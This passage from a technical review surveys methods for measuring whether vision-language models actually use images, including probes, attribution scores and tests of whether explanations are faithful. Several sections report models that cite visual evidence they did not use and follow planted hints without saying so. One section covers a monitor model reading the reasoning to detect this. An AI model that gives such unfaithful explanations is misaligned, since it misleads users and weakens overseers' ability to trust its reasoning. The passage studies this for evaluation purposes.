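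*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found a similar route in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which also processes sound. Cutting the links from video and sound to the question in the middle layers sharply lowered performance, while cutting their links to the last position changed almost nothing. The route in both studies differs from the direct one that Salazar and colleagues found for naming objects. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. Many questions in the LLaVA study contain the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", and in the patching experiments, listing the answers also shifted the route for naming towards the question's tokens.

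For longer outputs, *What's in the Image?* (2024) distinguishes three attention cuts. The first blocks attention from the generated words to the image, so visual information can reach them only through the question. The second blocks attention from the question to the image, and the third blocks both. Starting a cut at later layers shows how far into the network the output still depends on the blocked links.

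Knockout measures dependence on a link more directly than any attention share, but its results can be misleading. In the made-up head, cutting off the image tokens raised the output from about 2 to 5 only because the question's weight grew. An experimenter could mistake this rise for an effect of losing visual information, so blocking an equal number of other tokens is a useful control. A cut may also have no effect because the same information arrives by another route. Activation patching avoids the first problem if the experimenter replaces only the image tokens' values with those from another picture, which leaves the weights unchanged.

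### Training a probe

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. The experimenter runs the model on many labelled examples, such as pictures with and without a fork, and saves an activation vector $h$ for each. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

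is close to 1 for pictures with a fork and close to 0 for the others. The experimenter tests it on examples that were not part of its training.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) attaches such probes to the vision encoder, the projector and every layer of the language model to find where information about an object is lost. It trains the probes on normal images and tests them on counterfactual ones. This is a valuable control because a probe for forks could learn to recognise kitchens instead and still score well on normal images.

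The probe should be simple. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of text models, argues that a linear probe recovers only what the activations already encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the answer itself. Training both kinds shows how much this matters. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), a system for marking hallucinated passages in the output of vision-language models, a two-layer probe was only slightly better than a linear one. A second check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, since its score on the training examples then shows how much it can memorise. A third is to train a probe on activations from runs without the image. If it does as well as the original probe, the original's success doesn't depend on visual information.

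Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it reads. Suppose an activation has two components, $h = (c, g)$, where $c$ records the colour in the picture and $g$ records the colour the model would guess from the question. If the later layers compute the answer from $g$ alone, a probe with weights $w = (1, 0)$ reads the true colour every time, but the answer never depends on $c$. To test for use, the experimenter has to change $c$ and see whether the answer changes. For the same reason, the leg counts that probes recovered when models gave the familiar number are evidence only that the information was available. A failed probe is inconclusive too, since the model may encode the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

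### Probes for false claims about images

Several recent probes are designed to predict whether a model's claim about an image is false. *TruthPrInt* (2025) reads the activation just before the model writes the name of an object, so it can flag a likely error before the word appears. The paper reports that some features of hallucination carry over to other datasets and models.

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the outputs of all attention heads in all layers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this is about 131,000 numbers per example, far more than the 9,000 questions in POPE, so a probe could easily learn accidental patterns. VIB-Probe therefore compresses these outputs to 256 numbers and penalises any information they keep about the input, which should leave mainly the information that helps predict errors.

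With training and test examples from the same dataset, VIB-Probe's average AUROC over four models was 95.9% on POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, 86.7% on detailed descriptions (M-HalDetect) and 75.0% on image captions. To test VIB-Probe on less familiar images, Zhang, Wu and colleagues rotated the pictures, blurred them or changed their brightness, without training the detectors on such changes. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, where 50% is chance.

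| Detector | POPE, original | POPE, altered | Captions, original | Captions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the output (average entropy) | 77.4 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary probe | 94.7 | 76.9 | 72.3 | 63.2 |
| DHCP, a probe trained on attention patterns | 94.9 | 84.8 | 74.1 | 66.4 |
| VIB-Probe | 96.5 | 88.8 | 75.2 | 73.8 |

DHCP's results show that attention weights can help predict errors when a classifier learns which weights matter, although a simple share of attention is a poor measure of image use. All four detectors got worse on altered pictures, and the ordinary probe lost 18 points on POPE.

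The ordinary probe's performance fell even more, by 32.4%, when the researchers changed the task by training it on one part of POPE and testing it on M-HalDetect. If this figure is for AUROC and the probe started near its usual 94.7%, it ended at about 62 to 64%, closer to chance than to its original score. VIB-Probe transferred better, but an auditor would still have to test it on claims like those it is meant to check.

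When VIB-Probe predicted a high risk of error, Zhang, Wu and colleagues scaled down the attention heads that contributed most to the prediction and generated the word again. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained a hallucinated object fell from 59% to 45%, which suggests that the probe had found heads that affect the output. Shorter captions could produce part of this drop, because they name fewer objects. On POPE, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

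VIB-Probe is trained on labels that separate false claims from true ones, and the paper describes the true ones as visually grounded. The probe therefore learns to classify correct guesses from the language prior as grounded.

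## Whether a model's explanation reports the evidence it used

When a model writes "I can see in the image that the banana is green", it makes one claim about the photograph and another about itself. Anyone with the photograph can check whether the banana is green. The claim about the model is true only if the banana's colour helped to produce the answer. Checking this causal claim requires an intervention or a measurement of what contributed to the answer.

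Models explain their answers in two ways. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, usually because the user asked for a reason. Chain-of-thought reasoning comes before the answer and can therefore influence it.

### Comparing the text with the picture

The simplest test of a model's explanation is whether it fits the picture. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 pairs of pictures in which one to five objects differ in colour or position or are missing from one picture. General knowledge is little help in guessing which object moved. The researchers asked 12 models whether the pictures in each pair were the same and, separately, whether they were different. Claude-4.5-Haiku contradicted itself on 16.5% of the easy pairs and 37.5% of the hard ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so on 23.0% of the easy pairs and 12.2% of the hard ones. A low rate isn't necessarily a good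 sign, because a model that misses every difference never contradicts itself.

On pairs with several differences, GLM-4.5V noticed that something differed 92.5% of the time, but scored only 58.3% on how well its reasoning matched the actual differences. Lv and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but lying". A simpler explanation is that noticing a difference is easier than describing it. GLM-4.5V scored 69.6% on naming the kinds of object that had changed, so failure to recognise them could explain much of the gap.

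In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used object detectors and similar tools to check the visual claims in eight models' reasoning about videos and navigation. Models with a larger share of confirmed claims tended to maintain their performance better on unfamiliar data (a correlation of 0.83). The researchers consider this share independent of accuracy, but it ranks the eight models in the same order as accuracy does on all three of their benchmarks. The share may therefore mostly reflect general ability, and it can include correct guesses.

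### Editing the evidence that a model cites

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* tests the causal claim more directly, using a method called Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT). A language model extracts the visual features that an explanation cites, and an image editor changes one of them. Other software checks that the change is mostly confined to the right region, and the experimenter asks the tested model the same question again. In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as evidence. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

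An unchanged answer can still be correct. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights leaves enough evidence for "car". EDCT accepts that answer as long as the new explanation no longer cites the headlights. A language model judges the answer and the explanation separately, and the model being tested passes only if both fit the edited picture.

Six models passed between 44% (Gemma3-27B) and 60% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the tests, which came from 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. In all six, the explanation failed more often than the answer. These rates depend partly on which model extracts the features and judges the replies. Gemini's pass rate fell by 6 to 8 percentage points when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B in those roles. The check on edits is also loose, allowing changes to almost 30% of the pixels outside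 the target region.

A failure shows that the explanation doesn't fit the new picture, but the model may have misread the edit rather than misreported its evidence. A pass with an unchanged answer shows even less, because the car example would pass whether or not the headlights had contributed to the original answer. The EDCT paper therefore treats a pass only as the absence of a detected inconsistency.

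### CC-SHAP

CC-SHAP compares the inputs that drive the answer with those that drive the explanation, without editing anything in the picture. Parcalabescu and Frank developed it for language models and then applied it to the four decoders whose textual shares they had measured. It starts from the same normalised and averaged Shapley values as the textual share, but keeps their signs and doesn't add them up by modality. Input token $j$ has the contribution $c_j^A$ for the answer and $c_j^E$ for the explanation. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

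$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^A\, c_j^E}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^E)^2}}.$$

CC-SHAP is 1 if the inputs' contributions to the answer and to the explanation have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposite. Suppose the inputs are the word "banana", a patch showing the fruit and a patch showing leaves. They contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the answer, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to the explanation. CC-SHAP is then 0.72, even though the word contributed most to the answer and the fruit patch contributed most to the explanation.

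The table shows results for 100 questions from VQA and for the caption choices in VALSE. The first three columns of numbers are textual shares in per cent.

| Model | Answer (VQA) | Post-hoc explanation (VQA) | Chain of thought (VQA) | CC-SHAP, post-hoc (VQA) | CC-SHAP, post-hoc (VALSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
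| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

Parcalabescu and Frank interpret the negative scores as misalignment between answers and explanations. Scores of −0.04 to −0.07 are so close to zero that "unrelated" is a better description than "opposite". Sampling error also pulls the score towards zero, because the errors in the two lists are largely independent. If the errors in each list are as large as the true contributions, even a perfectly consistent model would score about 0.5.

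CC-SHAP doesn't account for what the explanation asserts. If a model guesses "yellow" from the question and then writes "I can see a yellow peel" from the same prior, the contributions match and the score is close to 1. A high score therefore can't confirm that the model saw the peel. The measure also takes about 7 minutes per example, or about 25 for the LLaVA-NeXT models.

### Why explanations use the image more

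Across all tasks, the textual share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations than for answers. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the difference was larger for chain-of-thought reasoning than for post-hoc explanations, except for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral on VQA and GQA.

A model that uses the image little when answering but more when explaining its answer may be justifying itself after the fact, by finding visual details that fit an answer it reached by other means. But explaining an answer is also a different task from giving one. When asked where a horse was, BakLLaVA answered "On sidewalk", with an image share of 10%. Its explanation described a rider, a buggy, several cars and traffic lights, and had an image share of 36%. Naming all those objects requires the image, however the model reached its answer.

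Both readings predict a lower textual share for explanations, so the measurement can't distinguish them. A useful control would be to ask the same model for a plain description of about the same length. If the description had the same image share as the explanation, the increase would come from describing things rather than from justifying the answer. Testing whether the cited details affected the answer would still require editing them.

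### Hints and corrupted reasoning

Older tests of explanations, which researchers designed for language models, edit the input or the reasoning and compare the answers before and after. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of them on the three older decoders:

- Counterfactual Edits inserts a word into the question, such as "trial-and-error" before "horse". A model fails if the insertion changes its answer and its explanation doesn't mention the word.
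- Biasing Features adds a hint such as "I think the answer is A". A model fails if it adopts the suggestion without mentioning it.
- Corrupting CoT cuts the chain of thought short, replaces part of it with filler or adds a mistake. A model passes if its answer changes, since this suggests that the answer depended on the reasoning. In a variant that only rewords the reasoning, it passes if its answer stays the same.

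On free-form questions, the models passed 99 to 100% of the tests that cut, replaced or falsified the reasoning, and none of those that reworded it. The pass rate for biasing hints was zero for two models and 9 to 14% for the third. These rates are extreme because a free-form answer rarely comes out in the same words twice. For example, after the researchers shortened its reasoning, BakLLaVA changed "a horse" to "The horse is standing on the side", which counted as a new answer. When nearly every answer counts as changed, models pass almost all the tests that require a change and fail almost all those that require the answer to stay the same. Counterfactual Edits gave less extreme rates of 27 to 42%.

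With multiple-choice questions, it is clear whether an answer has changed, and Parcalabescu and Frank consider the results on these questions meaningful. But on the MSCOCO caption task, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral changed its answer in 36% of cases whether they cut the reasoning short, added a mistake or only reworded it. The other two models show nearly the same pattern. Since rewording keeps the meaning of the reasoning, these pass rates seem to measure how unstable the answers are.

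A pass can also be meaningless. When asked whether a picture of an empty bench contained people, BakLLaVA gave the explanation "There is no image on this page to describe." It still passed the Counterfactual Edits test because no inserted word changed its answer.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the hint test to cues in the picture. They asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera and added cues such as a written hint or a thicker outline around one object. They looked only at cases where the answer followed the cue. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning often acknowledged the cue, but less often when it was in the picture than when it was in the text. Other models almost never acknowledged either kind. Some reasoning also contradicted the final answer. One model wrote that a refrigerator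 looked more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that such contradictions could be a warning sign when a model doesn't mention a cue.

### Reading image dependence from the reasoning

A second model could monitor the reasoning for such signs. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with geometry problems written entirely inside the picture. The only relevant text was a misleading hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had indicated answer B. The researchers used only problems that the model usually solved without the hint. They measured the hint's total effect as the increase in the probability of choosing the suggested answer. Most hints had a clear effect.

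The monitor, Qwen3-VL-32B, read the reasoning under two instructions. Under the first, it was told there might be a hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the model. Under the second, it was asked whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. Two instruction-tuned models seldom mentioned the hint, but their short reasoning often conflicted with the image, which helped the monitor identify reliance on text. Two models trained to reason mentioned the hint more often, but also worked it into long, coherent arguments that looked like visual reasoning. For these models, the monitor was better at detecting the hint's influence than at identifying reliance on text.

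A user rarely knows in advance which hint to look for, so the second condition is closer to ordinary use. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4-mini as the monitor in two cases and got similar scores. The reasoning models were also from a newer generation (Qwen3-VL instead of Qwen2.5-VL), so reasoning training may not be the only cause of the difference.

The same study tracked the probability of each answer as 18 models wrote their reasoning. The models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few, and later steps mostly reinforced it. Such reasoning may contribute little to the answer. The model could still have used the picture, by reading the answer from it immediately. On the geometry problems, though, reasoning-trained models became steadily more accurate as they used more of their reasoning.

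### Asking a model what it needed

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten models for statements that they could test directly, instead of interpreting free text. They gave a model one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and asked for an answer. They also asked what it would answer with both inputs and whether the one it had was sufficient. Then they supplied both and compared the answers. The table shows medians across the models and both choices of missing input.

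| Task | Predicted changes (%) | Actual changes (%) | Called insufficient (%) | Changes that the model had flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres from plot and poster | 9.6 | 70.1 | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| Parity of a function, as text and image | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Maximum flow in a network, as text and image | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Driving questions, with half of the cameras | 1.8 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 58.6 |

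The predicted changes exaggerate the models' error. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to its list of genres staying the same and no more than 10% to any other list. Its best single guess is the current list, which counts as predicting no change, even though it gives a change a 70% probability. The prompt also included a remark that repeating the current answer was normal. When Javadov and colleagues removed this remark and retested two models on film genres, the median predicted change rose from 10.3% to 32.0%.

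The judgements of sufficiency are better evidence, since they don't require the model to name a new answer. Models seldom called their input insufficient, and on film genres they missed most of the cases in which the second input changed the answer. When they did call it insufficient, the answer changed in a median of 77.6% of cases, not much more than the overall rate of 70.1%. These judgements were far more informative on the driving questions, where the answer changed in a median of 100% of the cases called insufficient, compared with 28.7% overall.

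The researchers also gave models both text and an image, and asked whether each alone would have led to the same answer. For film genres, the models stated that the plot alone would have given the same answer in 77% of cases, but it did so in 45%. For the poster alone, the figures were 37% and 36%. The models therefore overstated how often the text alone was enough, and so understated how much their answers depended on the image.

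The driving questions gave a more favourable result. When a model's statements singled out one set of cameras, that set contained the annotated evidence 97.3% of the time. The figure was 86.9% for sets singled out by comparing the model's answers when it was given each set alone. However, a model may select the rear cameras for a question about traffic behind the car based on the question alone, even if its answer didn't depend on them.

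Asking for an explanation can change behaviour. It lowered the open-weight models' performance by a median of 3.6 percentage points. *When to Call an Apple Red* found a similar effect in people. When 5 to 50% of an object was coloured, participants who stated their rule for colour words before labelling the drawings gave significantly different labels from those who stated it afterwards.

### Visual claims behind unchanged answers

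Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether answers that come with visual reasoning depend on the image. They put 400 medical questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two versions of it trained further with reinforcement learning, one on text alone and one on images with text. They asked each question with the right image and with a random one from the same benchmark. In 38 to 43% of all responses, the model made a visual claim not taken from the question and gave the same answer for both images. The paper calls this share the hallucinated visual reasoning rate. Among only the responses with such a claim, the rate was 53 to 61%. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* presents the 38 to 43% figure as a share of the visual claims rather than of all responses.

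An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the visual claim was false or irrelevant. If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and both scans show a normal liver, a model that reads them perfectly answers yes twice. On yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers, this would happen about half the time, so 53 to 61% can't be read as the share of claims without visual support. It is also unclear what the replacement images were, because *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports matching results for the same three models but describes the altered images as the originals with their patches scrambled.

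Comparing responses with and without visual claims partly avoids these problems. The percentages below come from adding up the published results for the four benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Same answer, with a visual claim (%) | Same answer, without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 44 |
| Trained on text | 54 | 39 |
| Trained on images with text | 61 | 58 |

In all three versions, answers that came with visual claims changed less often than answers without them. They should have changed more often if visual claims indicated dependence on the image. Only 105 to 127 responses per version had no visual claim, and the two groups contain different questions, so this isn't good evidence that visual claims signal less dependence. It also doesn't support treating them as a sign of greater dependence.

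The reasoning can also depend on the image even when the answer doesn't. When Zafar and colleagues replaced an abdominal scan with a chest X-ray, the text-trained version wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but then described a normal liver.

Written reasoning can't replace a measurement of image dependence, since models fluently describe visual details even of images they never received. But it can help an experimenter choose what to measure by naming particular features to edit. If a model writes that it followed a hint or that its evidence was insufficient, that is a specific reason to doubt that the image determined its answer. The absence of such a warning is weak reassurance, because models often gave none when a hint or a missing input affected their answers.

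## Testing whether the measurements are faithful

Three methods seem to give conflicting estimates of how much LXMERT relies on the image when it answers questions. In Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison, the text looks far more important than the image when inputs are deleted, moderately more important when they are randomly replaced, as in the Perceptual Score, and nearly equal in importance under MM-SHAP.

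The results look more alike on a common scale. The table shows how much accuracy LXMERT loses when one input is deleted or replaced. The last column gives the text's share of the two losses combined or, for MM-SHAP, the textual share.

| Method | Accuracy lost by changing the image (points) | Accuracy lost by changing the text (points) | Text's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 72.5 − 31 = 41.5 | 72.5 − 8 = 64.5 | 61 |
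| Random replacement | 69.0 − 36.5 = 32.5 | 69.0 − 27.4 = 41.6 | 56 |
| MM-SHAP | | | 51.5 |

All three methods rate the text as more important than the image, but they measure different things. Deletion measures how often LXMERT can be right with one input alone. Without the question, it can't tell whether the answer should be a colour or a number. Random replacement measures how often a misleading input turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A random question may have the same answer as the original, especially if both are yes-or-no questions. This may be why LXMERT scores 27% with a random question but only 8% with none. MM-SHAP averages changes in the answer's probability over partly masked inputs, whether or not the answer is correct.

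Parcalabescu and Frank still disagree with Gat and colleagues about LXMERT, and side with an earlier study that found a preference for images. But they cite LXMERT's textual share of 41.9% on VALSE, where the model judges captions instead of answering questions. The earlier study used a third task, predicting hidden words or image regions from the rest of the input. LXMERT could easily rely more on images for one task and more on text for another.

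Two findings about model size conflict in a similar way. The Visual Dependence results in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* suggest that larger models use images less. The LPB scores of Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues suggest that larger versions of Qwen3-VL rely less on their language prior, with mean scores of −0.197 at 2B, −0.172 at 4B, −0.355 at 8B and −0.371 at 32B. Both could be true, because a larger model may know enough to answer more benchmark questions without the picture, yet follow the picture more readily when it contradicts common sense.

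Neither finding is secure, though. If larger models have lower Visual Dependence because they know more, the effect should be clearest on MMMU's college-level questions, but there the smallest model in each of the three families had the lowest Visual Dependence. For Qwen3-VL, it was 18.6% at 2B, 21.1% at 8B and 19.9% at 30B. LPB, meanwhile, depends on how confident a model is without the picture. Suppose two models both give "yellow" a probability of 0.5 with everything masked and 0.2 with the question and a green banana. If the first gives "yellow" 0.90 from the text alone and the second gives it 0.99, their Shapley values sum to −0.78 and −0.90, even though both models end up with the same answer.

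### Deletion and insertion curves

If a heat map ranks the patches of an image correctly, hiding the top-ranked patches should quickly make the model's answer less likely. A deletion curve plots this decline as the experimenter hides more patches. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and plots the recovery as the experimenter restores patches in the same order.

Researchers have applied both tests to vision-language models. *GLIMPSE* (2025) reports that raw attention ranks patches better than attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers. At 30% of the patches, raw attention scored 0.72 on deletion (lower is better) and 0.25 on insertion (higher is better), compared with 0.90 and 0.13 for rollout. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tested its own heat maps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The heat maps matched or beat six alternatives,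 including both kinds of attention map. On COCO captions, their deletion score was 5.5% lower than the next best with 5% of the pixels hidden, and 2.6% lower with 30% hidden.

Heavily masked pictures look unlike anything in the training data, which can distort these curves. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) therefore reports results only up to 30% masking. *READ* (2026), a method for explaining predictions about video, runs its tests both by replacing hidden regions with the average of the clip and by removing their tokens from the sequence.

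Redundancy can also make a correct heat map look wrong. If a picture shows two yellow bananas, hiding one barely changes the answer because the other is still visible. The deletion curve stays flat until both are hidden, but the insertion curve rises as soon as the first banana is restored. A disagreement between the two curves can therefore be a sign of redundancy.

Even good curves confirm only the ranking of the scores. Suppose two words have scores of 0.4 and 0.3 and two patches have scores of 0.2 and 0.1, so the textual share is 70%. Squaring all four scores leaves the ranking and both curves unchanged but raises the textual share to 83%. One of Yuan and colleagues' tests ranks image and question tokens together, which can reveal that a method ranks the wrong modality highest, but the test can't show that a share of 70% is more accurate than one of 83%.

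### Randomised weights

Some heat maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, regardless of what the model has learned. To detect this, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing the model's weights with random values and computing the map again. If the map barely changes, it doesn't explain the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the popular methods guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed this test. A companion test uses a model trained on shuffled labels. The paper describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

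Two literature searches found no weight-randomisation test on a vision-language model that writes text. Results from other models show that the outcome can depend on how one compares the heat maps from before and after randomisation. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) studied an image-classifying transformer with a built-in heat map. After full randomisation, the top tenth of patches in the new map overlapped with those in the original by only 11%, about what chance would give. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.96, which on its own would look like a failure. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if they highlight different places.

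RISE, which scores patches by masking the image at random, kept a cosine close to 1, as did a version of attention rollout. But their rankings also deteriorated, and *qZACH-ViT* treats their good results on masking tests with caution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common measure of image similarity because traces of the input can keep it high after randomisation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports a clearer pass, with maps that lost their structure as soon as the researchers randomised one layer.

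The test would be easy to adapt to the textual share. A vision-language model with random weights has learned nothing about either modality, so its share would reflect the number of players, the masking and the sampling. Researchers could compare a trained model's share with that value instead of 50%.

### Models whose dependence is known

A stricter test uses a model whose dependence on each input is already known. Hasić and colleagues built digit classifiers of this kind on Gemma-3-4B. The classifier trained to name the number in the picture reached 95.4% accuracy, and the one trained to name the number in the text reached 100%. The numbers in the picture and text were independent, so neither classifier could have done so well without using the input that contained its number.

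The table compares several methods on 100 inputs per classifier. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the output's sensitivity to that value. CMA is Hasić and colleagues' own counterfactual method.

| Method | Image's share, picture task (%) | Image's share, text task (%) | Right modality first, picture task (%) | Right modality first, text task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 84 | 77 | 94 | 12 |
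| KernelSHAP | 63 | 52 | 99.7 | 40 |
| MM-SHAP | 45 | 35 | 28 | 97 |
| InterSHAP | 91 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| CMA | 88 | 5 | 100 | 100 |

Testing only one classifier would have been misleading. Input×Gradient looks excellent on the picture task because it puts the image first almost regardless of the task. MM-SHAP has the opposite tendency, but its image share was still 10 points higher when the image fully determined the answer than when the image was irrelevant. The share therefore partly reflects how much the model depends on the image, but on this evidence a difference between two shares is more trustworthy than either share alone.

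KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their opposite tendencies presumably come from the choice of players, the masking or the sampling.

This was an easy test for InterSHAP and CMA. Changing the relevant input destroys the right answer and changing the other has no effect, so a two-player game will almost certainly detect the difference. The task also lacks the language priors and redundant evidence that make ordinary questions about pictures hard to analyse.

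Hasić and colleagues also planted shortcuts, such as a three-by-three-pixel marker in the corner of some digit pictures and a hospital mark on some chest X-rays. They checked whether a method's scores were unusual when the classifier followed the mark. On the digits, the AUROC was 0.99 for both CMA and InterSHAP, 0.77 for KernelSHAP and 0.44 for MM-SHAP, where 0.5 is chance. On the X-rays, it was 1.00 for both CMA and InterSHAP and 0.36 for MM-SHAP. These figures come from at most 15 digit pictures or 10 X-rays of each kind, and the researchers designed the benchmark for their own method.

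A model's structure can also provide a known answer to check a measurement against. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) analyses models that predict cancer survival from tissue images and gene activity. The two inputs can't interact in a model that only adds together a score for each, and InterSHAP correctly gave an interaction of zero in this case, to within rounding error.

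The X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues includes similar controls for swapped images. The text-only model had a swap specificity premium of zero, as it should, and the image-only classifier had a premium of 42 points. A model that depends entirely on the image can therefore have a premium well below 100.

### Repeating the measurement

Repeated runs show how precise a method is, but not whether it is right. In Hasić and colleagues' picture task, MM-SHAP's average shares had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points over three repetitions, even though the method ranked the wrong modality first for most inputs.

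Single examples vary much more than averages. Parcalabescu and Frank report a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points between examples, and they used ten times as many coalitions for the individual cases they illustrate. Halving the random error takes about four times as many coalitions. For Wang and Wang's method, increasing the coalitions from 32 to 128 raised the time per example from 17.5 to 70 seconds.

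Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues checked Shapley's axioms directly on 32 examples, using KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. The efficiency axiom requires the values to add up to the full change in output, but their sum differed from a fresh measurement of that change by 11% on average and by 51% at worst. The symmetry axiom requires players that contribute equally to have equal values, but the values of players that contributed almost equally differed by 0.41 of the standard deviation among all players in the example. Part of these gaps comes from noise in the checks, which used only 32 coalitions per example. Still, the gaps are a reason not to read much into small differences between the values of two words or patches.

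Retraining a model can change the result more than repeating the measurement does. In the cancer study, InterSHAP for one architecture averaged 4.8% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. A result for one trained model may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture.

### What stands in for the missing image

Every masking method has to put something in place of what it removes, and the substitute can affect the answer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tried four methods besides blocked attention and a black image in their POPE comparison. They also tested all six by removing the whole image and keeping the question. If the removal leaves nothing behind, the model's answer distribution should match the one it gives from text alone. The table shows how far the two distributions diverged, along with the mean LPB on the questions the model got wrong.

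| How the image tokens were removed or replaced | Divergence from the text-only answer | Mean LPB, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to them blocked | 0.37 | +0.18 |
| Average image token | 1.38 | −0.15 |
| Padding token | 1.45 | +0.03 |
| Black image | 2.72 | −0.15 |
| Blurred image | 3.14 | +0.14 |
| Grey image | 3.27 | −0.03 |

Blocking attention came closest to truly removing the image. The black image may have produced a large divergence because "no" is the right answer to a POPE question about a black picture, rather than because the model malfunctions on unnatural inputs. In that case, the experimenter has measured the effect of replacing the original with a black picture, not the effect of removing the picture altogether.

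An input that was never there can even receive credit for the answer. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls this phantom attribution. The study concerns models that predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. For 307 people, Kamalov had complete data of six kinds, hid every combination of four of them (brain scans, amyloid scans, spinal fluid and genotype), and filled the gaps in five different ways. The phantom share is the part of the summed absolute Shapley values that belongs to the hidden data,

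$$\mathrm{PAM} = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} |\phi_k|}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\phi_k|},$$

where $K$ is the number of kinds of data and $M$ is the set of hidden ones.

| How the model handled missing data | Phantom share, average person as reference (%) | Phantom share, sample of people as reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0 | 18 |
| Several plausible values | 21 | 23 |
| Average value plus a "missing" flag | 12 | 12 |
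| Learned placeholder | 20 | 14 |
| Token removed | 19 | 13 |

Missing data get credit whenever their substitute and the reference input lead to different outputs. The first row shows zero because the substitute and the reference are both the average value, so the difference between them is zero for any model. With a sample of people as the reference, the same models had a phantom share of 18%. This rose to between 28% and 45% when all four kinds of data were missing.

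Kamalov's models process measurements, some of them derived from scans, rather than pictures, so these percentages don't carry over to vision-language models, but the mechanism does. If a grey square stands in for a photograph that failed to upload, Shapley values can credit an image the user never supplied, unless the reference input is the same grey square. If it is, the image gets zero by construction, so the zero isn't evidence that the method works. Phantom credit can also affect the explanations written from these attributions. When Kamalov had language models turn the attributions into medical reports, the models were more likely to cite a missing test as evidence if its phantom share was higher.

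Filling the hidden part of a picture with realistic content from an image generator creates another problem. Suppose a model judges a banana only by its peel, and the leaves around it are a sign that the fruit is unripe. If the experimenter hides the peel and keeps the leaves, a good generator will paint a green peel, and the model will answer "green". The experimenter then wrongly attributes the answer to the leaves, which the model never uses. Black squares avoid this error but produce unnatural pictures, so the experimenter has to choose which distortion to accept.

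### What attribution cannot establish

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved limits that better sampling cannot remove. Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, as standard Shapley methods are. Completeness is the efficiency axiom, which here means that the feature scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the reference inputs. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

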